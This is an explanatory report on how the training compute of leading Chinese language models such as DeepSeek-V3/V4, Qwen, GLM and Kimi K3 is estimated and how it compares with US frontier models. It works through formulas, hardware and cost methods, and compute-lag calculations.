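# Training compute of leading Chinese AI models relative to the US frontier

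## What is training compute, and whose models are compared?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication, and write 1e25 FLOP to mean 10 to the power of 25 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that the first model in its database to pass 1e26 FLOP was Grok-3, which the US company xAI released in February 2025.

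China's leading language models have generally been trained with less compute than the largest US ones, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips that provide it. The Chinese models have still stayed fairly close in ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute can make up by using it more efficiently. Answering this requires measuring the gaps in compute and ability, which are both easy to mismeasure.

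### Why more compute has meant better models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well. The prediction error that remains is the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of models of many sizes and found that it falls as a power law in compute $C$:

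$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

This holds as long as the model and its training text grow along with the compute. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, though they expected the curve to flatten eventually.

A given drop in loss does not produce a fixed gain in exam scores or coding ability. The scaling law also describes what happens when a lab scales up one training recipe, so it is not enough to determine which of two labs has the better model when their recipes differ, as they do here.

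### Six operations per parameter per token

A short formula leads from a model's description to its compute:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the model to reduce the error. This requires two calculations, one for the parameters and one for the signals passing between layers. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains this reasoning, and Kaplan and colleagues also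 arrive at six.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. In the models in the GPT-3 paper, attention typically took less than 10% of the total compute. Its share grows with text length. More exact formulas, such as the one in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), keep the factor of six and add a term for text length.

Meta's Llama 3.1 makes a convenient test, since Meta published both the ingredients and the answer. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the largest version has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying out gives 3.8e25 FLOP, and 3.8e25 is the figure Meta reports. (Meta may well have used the same formula, in which case the match is weaker evidence than it looks.)

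### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Llama 3.1 is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all of its parameters. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the main Chinese developers, instead build their large models as mixtures of experts (MoE). Much of an MoE network consists of parallel blocks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are its active parameters. The idle experts do no arithmetic for that token, so $N$ in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, follows this convention, as does *ÜberWeb* (2026) in its table of open models.

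Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 100 billion parameters. Every token uses 10 billion of them, and the other 90 billion are split evenly among 90 experts. If the router sends each token to 10 experts, 20 billion parameters are active per token. Training on 10 trillion tokens then takes 6 × 20 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2e24 FLOP. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would take 6e24 FLOP to train on the same text, five times as much.

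A headline figure such as "a trillion parameters" is therefore a poor guide to training compute. Moonshot's model in *Kimi K2* (2025) has 1.04 trillion parameters, but it uses only 32.6 billion of them for each token because it activates 8 of its 384 experts. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.0e24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 has well under half as many parameters but took more than twelve times the compute. Using Kimi K2's total parameter count in the formula would overstate its compute by a factor of 32.

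A model's total and active parameter counts can move in opposite directions. Kimi K2 largely follows DeepSeek-V3's design but has 54% more parameters in total and 13% fewer active ones. Both counts grew in Moonshot's next big step, Kimi K3, but the active count grew faster than the total. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active, according to the model card in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. That is 2.7 times Kimi K2's total and 3.2 times its active count.

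A model trained with more FLOP is not necessarily better. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports that the base version of that model performs on par with its earlier V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash activates at most 16 billion parameters per token, while V4-Pro activates 49 billion. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), so V4.1-Flash would have needed about 100 trillion to match its training compute, and it very probably used less compute than that. The tests were DeepSeek's own, so the result warrants some caution. Other models likely perform worse than their compute suggests. For example, Epoch AI considers xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size.

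### What the count includes

Training has two stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training covers all later training and teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

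After pre-training V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. The 33 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, so they exclude this work. An estimate based on the formula and a published token count is therefore a lower bound, and the true total could be well above it for a model with heavy reinforcement learning.

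The final training run is the run that produces the released model. According to Epoch AI, published figures for a model's training compute usually refer to this run and exclude earlier experiments and failed runs. R&D compute is all the compute a lab uses to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data generation and final training runs. The final runs account for the smaller part of it.

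DeepSeek's famous cost figure of $5.576 million covers the training of the base model beneath DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that shook stock markets in January 2025. It excludes the earlier research and experiments, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out. Epoch AI considers many of the claims about how cheap R1 was to be overstated.

Training compute does not include the compute used to serve users, though serving also takes many chips, often the same ones. A model answering a question runs only forward passes, so each token takes about two operations per active parameter, instead of six in training. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) uses this lower rate for work that needs no backward pass. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction somewhat less clear, because the model has to generate attempts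 before it can learn from them, and those forward passes count as training even though they resemble serving.

### The developers

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and publishes unusually detailed accounts of how it trains its models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Zhipu AI, which came out of Tsinghua University and now goes by Z.ai abroad, makes GLM. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao and Seed models. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, trains the Pangu models but is more relevant to this report for its Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to chips from the US designer Nvidia. Meituan, best known for food delivery, makes LongCat.

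The US labs in the comparison are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Meta's Llama 3.1 is useful mainly because its training compute is public. Chinese developers compare themselves with the same companies. Moonshot, for example, conceded on its site that Kimi K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall (Kimi, 2026).

DeepSeek and Moonshot have published active-parameter and token counts for several of their main models, while the big US labs mostly keep theirs secret. Outsiders can therefore often calculate a Chinese model's training compute from published counts, but they usually have to estimate it for a US model.

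### Ratios and lags

The compute ratio is the training compute of a US run divided by that of a Chinese run at a stated date. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4e24 FLOP to train and that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released shortly before it, took 4e25, a ratio of 10. Epoch AI calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. The figure, and therefore the ratio, depends on the assumptions that o1 started from GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute.

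The compute lag puts the distance in time: it runs from a US run to the first Chinese run of the same training compute. At the level of 1e26 FLOP, for instance, the clock started with Grok-3 in February 2025. A ratio converts into an approximate lag if one knows how fast the leader's runs have been growing. With growth by a factor $g$ each year, a ratio $R$ corresponds to

$$\text{lag in years} \approx \frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

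Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that pace, a tenfold gap in compute means a lag of about 19 months. If the leading runs grew only threefold a year, the same gap would mean a lag of 25 months. These estimates are rough because the 4.4-fold rate is for AI models in general and may not fit the few largest US language models of the last two or three years.

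The capability lag is the time between a US model and the first Chinese model that matches it on a stated measure of ability. The choice of measure can change the estimated lag severalfold. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 one to two months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which leans towards everyday coding and office tasks. The same model was four to five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits statistically to results on many benchmarks.

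Those are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Calculating them mostly requires looking up release dates. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ by several months, as they do for Kimi K3. scaling01 computed a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for it, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That score falls between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro and gives a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. By then, the best US model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, with a derived score of about 161. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year and would reach 161 in December 2026 at that pace, which gives a forward-looking lag of 8.6 months from the release of Mythos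 Preview. Z.ai's trend gives 8.8 months, and the combined trend of the leading Chinese models gives 11.

So the same analyst, using the same set of scores, can describe Kimi K3 as five months behind or as nine to eleven months behind. The two kinds of lag agree only if both sides improve at the same steady pace. When the leader makes a sudden jump, the forward-looking lag lengthens immediately, but the backward-looking lag does not reflect the jump until the follower reaches the level the leader jumped from.

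## How is a model's training compute estimated?

Outsiders cannot measure a model's training compute from the finished model, so they estimate it from what the developer discloses. The best estimates come from multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, or the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran. If the developer has disclosed only a training cost, outsiders can convert it into chip time. If only the model's test results are available, Epoch AI infers the compute from those.

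DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, is a good worked example because DeepSeek published enough information to try the first three methods on the same training run.

### Counting parameters and tokens

The formula $C \approx 6ND$ needs only the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training, so

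$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Anyone can verify the parameter count by adding up the parameters used for each token, because DeepSeek released the model. The only source for the number of training tokens is DeepSeek itself.

The factor of six is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training models on the Hugging Face platform, uses a factor between 5 and 8 depending on the architecture, with a default of 6 for GPT-style models. The full range would put V3 between 2.7e24 and 4.4e24 FLOP, but V3 is a GPT-style model, so it should fall well inside that range.

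*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from DeepSeek, gives a more exact count of about 250 billion training operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens. The simple formula gives 222 billion, and attention probably explains most of the difference. DeepSeek's count leaves out about half of the full attention calculation, which is unnecessary because each token attends only to the tokens before it. Some researchers include that half, which raises the figure to about 280 billion.

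| How V3's operations are counted | Operations per token | Pre-training total | Implied utilisation (16-bit peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 billion | 3.3e24 FLOP | 35% |
| With the necessary half of attention | 250 billion | 3.7e24 FLOP | 39% |
| With all of attention | 280 billion | 4.1e24 FLOP | 44% |

Reasonable estimates can therefore differ by about a quarter even when a run's details are public. The 3.3e24 figure is the most useful for comparing models, because few developers publish anything more exact than the two inputs to the simple formula.

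The formula also misses some smaller amounts of computation. DeepSeek trained V3 with an extra module that predicts tokens further ahead and that users can discard after training. To save memory, its software also recalculated some intermediate values instead of storing them. A count based on the finished model probably leaves out the arithmetic for both. A bigger problem is that many developers never publish a token count, and the formula can't be used without one.

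### Counting chips and hours

The second method starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{time} \times \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For V3, sending tokens to experts on other machines would have taken about as long as the arithmetic, so DeepSeek wrote software to do both at once.

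DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for V3's pre-training on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with US export limits. The H800's peak is 9.89e14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Running flat out for all those hours, the chips would have performed

$$2.664 \times 10^{6} \times 3600 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

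Dividing 3.3e24 by 9.5e24 gives a utilisation of about 35%, which is believable. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) suggests 30% as a reasonable baseline.

The chip-hours and the token count are also consistent. Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 H800s. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported. This is reassuring, but it only checks DeepSeek's numbers against each other. Zhao and colleagues also report utilisation of 39% or 44%, but this isn't independent evidence for the FLOP count because they calculated it from that count.

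The reported GPU-hours do allow a plausibility check. If DeepSeek had reported a third as many, the implied utilisation would have been 104% of the 16-bit peak, which is impossible for a run in 16-bit arithmetic.

DeepSeek did most of V3's large matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. It kept attention, the input and output layers and a few other sensitive parts in higher precision. Using 8-bit numbers doesn't change the FLOP count, since a multiplication counts once regardless of precision, but it raises the peak speed and so lowers the utilisation. Against a doubled peak, V3's utilisation was only about 17%. (Denain and Wu use a lower 8-bit peak of 1.513e15, which would make it 23%.) Because the run mixed precisions, the right peak is somewhere between the 16-bit and 8-bit figures, and the plausibility test is weaker than it first appears. An analyst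 who had only the GPU-hours and applied 35% utilisation to the doubled peak would estimate 6.6e24 FLOP, twice the real amount.

The hardware method is most useful when the token count is missing, but the analyst must then assume a utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s, which is lower than Epoch AI's usual default because the H800 has slower connections between chips. Applied to V3's GPU-hours, that range gives 1.4e24 to 3.3e24 FLOP. V3's compute is at the top of that range, so a careful analyst without the token count would probably have guessed too low.

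Developers are often vague about hardware as well. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, counts chip-hours as disclosed even if they are given to only one significant figure, so "2 million hours" could mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5 million. The study gives no credit to a developer that names the hardware it generally uses but not what it used for the model in question. That standard seems right to me for estimating compute too, because the size of a lab's cluster doesn't show how much of it was used for one model, or for how long.

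### Working back from a cost

Dividing a model's training cost by the rental price of a chip-hour gives an estimate of the chip-hours used, which the hardware method then converts to compute. This approach therefore has all the weaknesses of the hardware method, plus uncertainty about the rental price and about what the cost covers.

Estimates of training compute can span a wide range. Comments from Anthropic suggested that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI used this figure to estimate the model's training compute at between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP, a roughly ninefold range.

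DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 is unusually easy to convert into chip-hours, because DeepSeek calculated it from them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for training the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek multiplied the total, 2.788 million, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the figure is an estimate rather than a billed amount. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu consider plausible, the same chip-hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

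Besides the earlier research and experiments, the figure leaves out researchers' salaries, which a price per chip-hour can't include. It probably also leaves out the training of the R1-series model from which DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 during post-training, since the 5,000 post-training hours look far too few to cover it.

The research omitted from DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure could easily have cost several times as much as the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on R&D compute in total. This range is only illustrative, because DeepSeek wasn't one of the three companies and the error bars on each share are wide.

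An even smaller number followed in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper on R1. Its supplementary material put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. A table in the revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks this into 147,000 H800 hours at the same assumed $2:

- 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, a forerunner that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone
- 5,000 hours for creating fine-tuning data
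- 41,000 hours for R1 itself

All of this work started from the finished V3 base model, so the $294,000 is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on that model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out. The table also omits preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips. Adding R1's hours to those for V3's base gives about 2.9 million hours, or $5.9 million, of which the $294,000 is about 5%.

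### Why reinforcement learning escapes the simple formula

A developer knows the length of the text it chose for pre-training, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training text, and the length depends on how long its answers turn out to be. Developers rarely publish the total length of this text, so $D$ is usually missing for reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero's total training compute can't be determined precisely, even though the model is well documented. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. The cap on answer length was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached the cap, the model would have generated about 210 billion tokens. If the average answer was 4,000 tokens long, the total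 was about 21 billion.

The usual factor of six is wrong here too, because generating each token adds two operations per active parameter, for a total of eight. With 37 billion active parameters, this gives 6e22 FLOP for answers at the length cap and 6e21 for the shorter answers. These estimates still omit some computation, such as the passes through a frozen copy of the model that DeepSeek used to keep the model from drifting too far during training.

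The hardware method works better because chip-hours include everything the chips did. But utilisation is hard to estimate, and it is low because generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. Applying both ranges to R1's 147,000 chip-hours gives 5e21 to 1e23 FLOP.

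That is a twentyfold range, but it hardly affects the estimate for R1, because even the upper end is only about 3% of V3's pre-training compute. For a model with much heavier reinforcement learning, the same uncertainty could make the whole estimate unreliable.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither tokens nor hardware nor cost, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's performance through imputation, which means filling in a missing value from related data. It collects benchmark scores for models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the unknown model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks as the final estimate.

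To see how well this works, Epoch AI removed models with known compute one at a time and estimated each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Some of the individual results were:

| Model left out | True compute | Imputed compute | Imputed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
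| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |

Imputation overestimated the compute of all three Chinese models and underestimated Llama's. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but there is good reason to expect one. The curve describes how much compute a typical model in the sample needed to reach a given score. A lab with a better training recipe needs less, so imputation overestimates its compute. DeepSeek-V2 scored as well as a typical model trained with 4.6 times its compute, so its estimate was 4.6 times the actual figure. Training aimed at the benchmarks would also inflate the estimate.

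Epoch AI tried to limit the problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This helps for models of the same generation, but as training methods improve, the curves increasingly overstate the compute used to train later models. For that reason, Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1, whose scores partly reflect the extra compute they use while answering.

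Epoch AI lists Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus at 3.6e25 FLOP, nearly as much as Llama 3.1 405B. It apparently imputed this figure, which is therefore likely to be too high. If the method overstated it as much as it did for Qwen2.5-72B, the true figure would be about 1.9e25 FLOP. If the error was as large as for DeepSeek-V2, it would be about 8e24 FLOP.

Comparing the training compute of Chinese and US models is meant to test whether Chinese labs get equal scores from less compute. Imputed figures can't be evidence for or against this, because imputation assumes that models with equal scores used about equal compute.

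### Why the Chinese figures are firmer

Epoch AI labels its estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. Its mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP included four language models from China, and all but GLM-4-Plus had high-precision estimates. By contrast, its estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 was speculative, inferred from the likely size of earlier Claude models. Epoch AI gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but judged that both had probably passed the threshold.

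The precision labels depend on what a developer discloses, not on its nationality. Two US models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok-3, both had high-precision labels. If a Chinese lab stopped publishing token counts, its training compute would become as hard to estimate as OpenAI's.

Excluding the undisclosed models would remove many of the largest US runs, so for a comparison of Chinese and other models in January 2025, Epoch AI imputed compute for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It considered these figures too speculative for its regular dataset, and found that including them made no noticeable difference to the overall trends. A few bad estimates have little effect on a trend across dozens of models, but one bad estimate can distort the ratio between one US model and one Chinese model. If the US figure is off by a factor of two, so is the ratio, even if a Chinese developer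 such as DeepSeek counted its training tokens accurately.

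## How much compute went into the leading Chinese models?

Most of the leading Chinese models with published parameter and token counts took between 2.5e24 and 1e25 FLOP to pre-train. Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably took about 2e25, but that estimate depends on a token count Moonshot hasn't released. ByteDance and Zhipu may have trained models at a similar scale in 2024, so the largest Chinese runs may have hardly grown in two years.

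In the table below, "formula" means the estimate counts six operations per active parameter per token and covers only pre-training. The inputs for GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-Plus come from a newsletter article, *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026). *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) is the source of the inputs for Meituan's LongCat-2.0. The estimates and confidence labels for GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus and Doubao-pro come from Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025. For the other models, confidence is high if the developer disclosed both the active parameter count and the token count, and lower if one had to be assumed.

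| Released | Model | Active / total parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | GLM-4 (0116) | not listed | not listed | 1.2e25 | Parameters and tokens | High |
| Aug 2024 | GLM-4-Plus | undisclosed | undisclosed | 3.6e25 | Imputed from benchmarks | Low |
| Sep 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 72B (dense) | 18T | 7.9e24 | Formula | High |
| 2024 | Doubao-pro | not listed | not listed | 2.5e25 | Parameters and tokens | High |
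| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 37B / 671B | 14.8T | 3.3e24 | Formula | High |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 37B / 671B | V3's, plus reinforcement learning | 4e24 | Epoch AI's estimate | High |
| Apr 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 22B / 235B | 36T | 4.8e24 | Formula | High |
| Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | 32.6B / 1.04T | 15.5T | 3.0e24 | Formula | High |
| Jul 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 32B / 355B | 23T | 4.4e24 | Formula | High |
| Sep 2025 | Qwen3-Max | undisclosed / over 1T | 36T | 6.5e24 to 1.9e25 | Formula, assumed active share | Low |
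| Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 32.6B / 1.04T | K2's, plus 15T | 6.0e24 | Formula | Medium |
| Feb 2026 | GLM-5 | 40B / 744B | 28.5T | 6.8e24 | Formula | High |
| Feb 2026 | Qwen3.5-Plus | 17B / 397B | undisclosed | 2.9e24 to 3.7e24 | Formula, assumed tokens | Medium |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13B / 284B | 32T | 2.5e24 | Formula | High |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49B / 1.6T | 33T | 9.7e24 | Formula | High |
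| Jun 2026 | LongCat-2.0 | 48B / 1.6T | over 35T | 1.0e25 | Formula | High |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | 104B / 2.8T | undisclosed | 1.8e25 to 2.3e25 | Formula, assumed tokens | Medium |

Two rows include the compute of an earlier row, so adding up the column would count some training twice. DeepSeek built R1 on the finished V3 base model, and Moonshot built K2.5 on K2. R1's figure of 4e24 is about 20% above V3's, although the training DeepSeek added for R1 took only about 5% as many chip-hours as V3 did. Most of the difference probably comes from how the operations were counted.

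### DeepSeek

*DeepSeek-V4* gives "more than 32T" training tokens in its summary, but the body lists 33 trillion for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for V4-Flash. With 33 trillion tokens, V4-Pro's training compute comes to 9.7e24 FLOP. Using 32 trillion instead gives 9.4e24, so estimates slightly below 9.7e24 don't indicate a real disagreement.

The true number of operations is likely somewhat higher. The formula ignores attention, which takes more compute as texts get longer, and DeepSeek gradually lengthened its training texts from about 4,000 tokens to a million. V4's form of attention skips much of this work on long texts, so it adds less compute than V3's design would. DeepSeek also responded to sudden jumps in the loss by rolling the model back to an earlier state and resuming training. A count of training tokens normally wouldn't include the discarded work. DeepSeek describes the overall overhead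 of its eventual fix as negligible, but doesn't say how much compute the earlier rollbacks wasted.

Post-training is a bigger unknown. At the end of July 2026, DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash with the same architecture and size as the April preview. Cunningham's article reports DeepSeek's claim that the update substantially outperforms the V4-Pro preview on several agent and coding benchmarks, and attributes the gains to additional post-training. If DeepSeek's claim is right, a model with 2.5e24 FLOP of pre-training now beats one with 9.7e24 on some tasks. Some of the difference may come from extra compute that DeepSeek hasn't disclosed, and some from better training data or methods. The table doesn't help separate these, because its V4-Flash row would be the same before and after the update.

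DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash very probably took less compute, so V4-Pro is likely still DeepSeek's largest run among the models discussed here.

### GLM

The training compute of Z.ai's models since 2025 is fairly easy to estimate. GLM-4.5 activates 32 billion parameters and was trained on 23 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.4e24 FLOP. For GLM-5, *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, or 6.8e24 FLOP. The article is a secondary source, but its figures are specific, and its token count for the previous generation matches GLM-4.5's.

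Z.ai has since released GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. The numbering suggests that both are built on GLM-5's base model. If so, most of their training compute is the same 6.8e24 FLOP, and the rest is later training that the formula can't estimate without a token count. If either uses a new base model, it would need its own row in the table.

Both GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 apparently used less compute than GLM-4 did in January 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4 used 1.2e25 FLOP and labels the estimate high-precision. If this figure is correct, Z.ai's best-documented recent run used a little over half as much compute as one it completed two years earlier, when the company was called Zhipu.

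### Qwen

Alibaba trained its dense Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens. This took 7.9e24 FLOP, 2.6 times as much as Kimi K2, which came out ten months later and has 14 times as many total parameters. Qwen2.5-72B took more compute mostly because it has 2.2 times as many active parameters, and partly because it was trained on slightly more tokens.

Alibaba then moved its flagships to mixture-of-experts models, and the compute of its open models fell. Qwen3-235B trained on twice as much text as Qwen2.5-72B but took about 40% less compute, because it activates only 22 billion parameters per token. Qwen3.5-Plus activates just 17 billion. Its token count is unknown, but other large Chinese models since 2025 with known counts mostly trained on 28.5 to 36 trillion tokens. A count in that range would put Qwen3.5-Plus between 2.9e24 and 3.7e24 FLOP. It would have needed about 77 trillion tokens to match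 Qwen2.5-72B's compute.

Training compute for the closed Qwen3-Max is much harder to estimate because Alibaba hasn't said how many of its parameters are active. It says only that the model has more than a trillion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens. The models in the table activate between about 3% of their parameters (Kimi K2, V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0) and 9% (Qwen3-235B). At a trillion parameters, that would mean 30 to 90 billion active, or 6.5e24 to 1.9e25 FLOP. The total could be well above a trillion, which would raise both ends of the range.

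Generation speed is weak evidence of how much compute Qwen3-Max took to train. *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* reports that Qwen3.5-Plus generates text 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max at a context length of 32,000 tokens. If speed depended only on active parameters, Qwen3-Max would have about 146 billion of them and would have taken 3.2e25 FLOP to train, more than Kimi K3. But the advantage grows to 19 times at 256,000 tokens, and neither model's parameter count changes with context length. Qwen3.5-Plus's more efficient attention must therefore explain a good part of the advantage, so 146 billion is probably too high. Still, we can't conclude that Qwen3-Max took less compute than K3 just because K3 is the larger model on paper.

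### Kimi K2.5 and K3

*DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* says that K2.5 builds on K2 and trained on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, which implies that these tokens came on top of K2's 15.5 trillion. The second stage took about 2.9e24 FLOP, bringing the total to 6.0e24. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot describes training on text and images jointly instead of adding images near the end, as developers conventionally do. This doesn't change the calculation much, because images are turned into tokens that go through the same network as text.

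K3's compute is the most important number in the table, and it depends on a guess about the number of training tokens. Moonshot's launch post (Kimi) gives no token count, and Cunningham, whose article appeared days after the technical report, writes that Moonshot has not disclosed the training corpus. The active-parameter count is reliable. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives it as 104.2 billion, so each trillion tokens adds about 6.3e23 FLOP.

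| Tokens K3 trained on | Why this number | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5T | Same as Kimi K2 | 9.7e24 |
| 28.5T | Same as GLM-5 | 1.8e25 |
| 33T | Same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1e25 |
| 35T | Same as LongCat-2.0 | 2.2e25 |
| 40T | Needed to equal Doubao-pro | 2.5e25 |
| 50T | A much larger corpus | 3.1e25 |
| 160T | Needed to reach 1e26 FLOP | 1.0e26 |

The first row is unlikely. Moonshot had already trained on about 30 trillion tokens across K2 and K2.5, and it had little reason to train a model with three times as many active parameters on half as much text. It could hardly have saved compute by continuing from K2's weights, since K3 has a different architecture. A corpus of 28.5 to 36 trillion tokens, in line with K3's competitors, would give 1.8e25 to 2.3e25 FLOP. Moonshot could have gone outside that range, which is based on what other labs did. It is very unlikely that K3's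 pre-training passed 1e26 FLOP, because reaching that level would have taken more than four times as many tokens as any model in the table is known to have trained on.

Cunningham also assumes 35 trillion tokens but arrives at 2.4e25 FLOP, about 10% more than the 2.2e25 the formula gives. Cunningham reports using the standard six-operation formula, which does reproduce the article's figure for LongCat-2.0. The article also describes K3's compute as "slightly more than twice" LongCat's, which fits 2.2e25 better than 2.4e25. The higher figure may include an allowance that the article doesn't mention, or it may be a mistake. The difference hardly matters for the comparison, since the uncertainty about the token count is larger.

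Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain in "scaling efficiency" over K2, meaning that, by its own measurements, K2's recipe would need about 2.5 times as much compute to do as well as K3's. This gain is separate from the increase in training compute. K3 used 2.2e25 FLOP, roughly seven times as much as K2. If Moonshot's measurements hold at that scale, matching K3 with K2's recipe would take about 18 times K2's compute.

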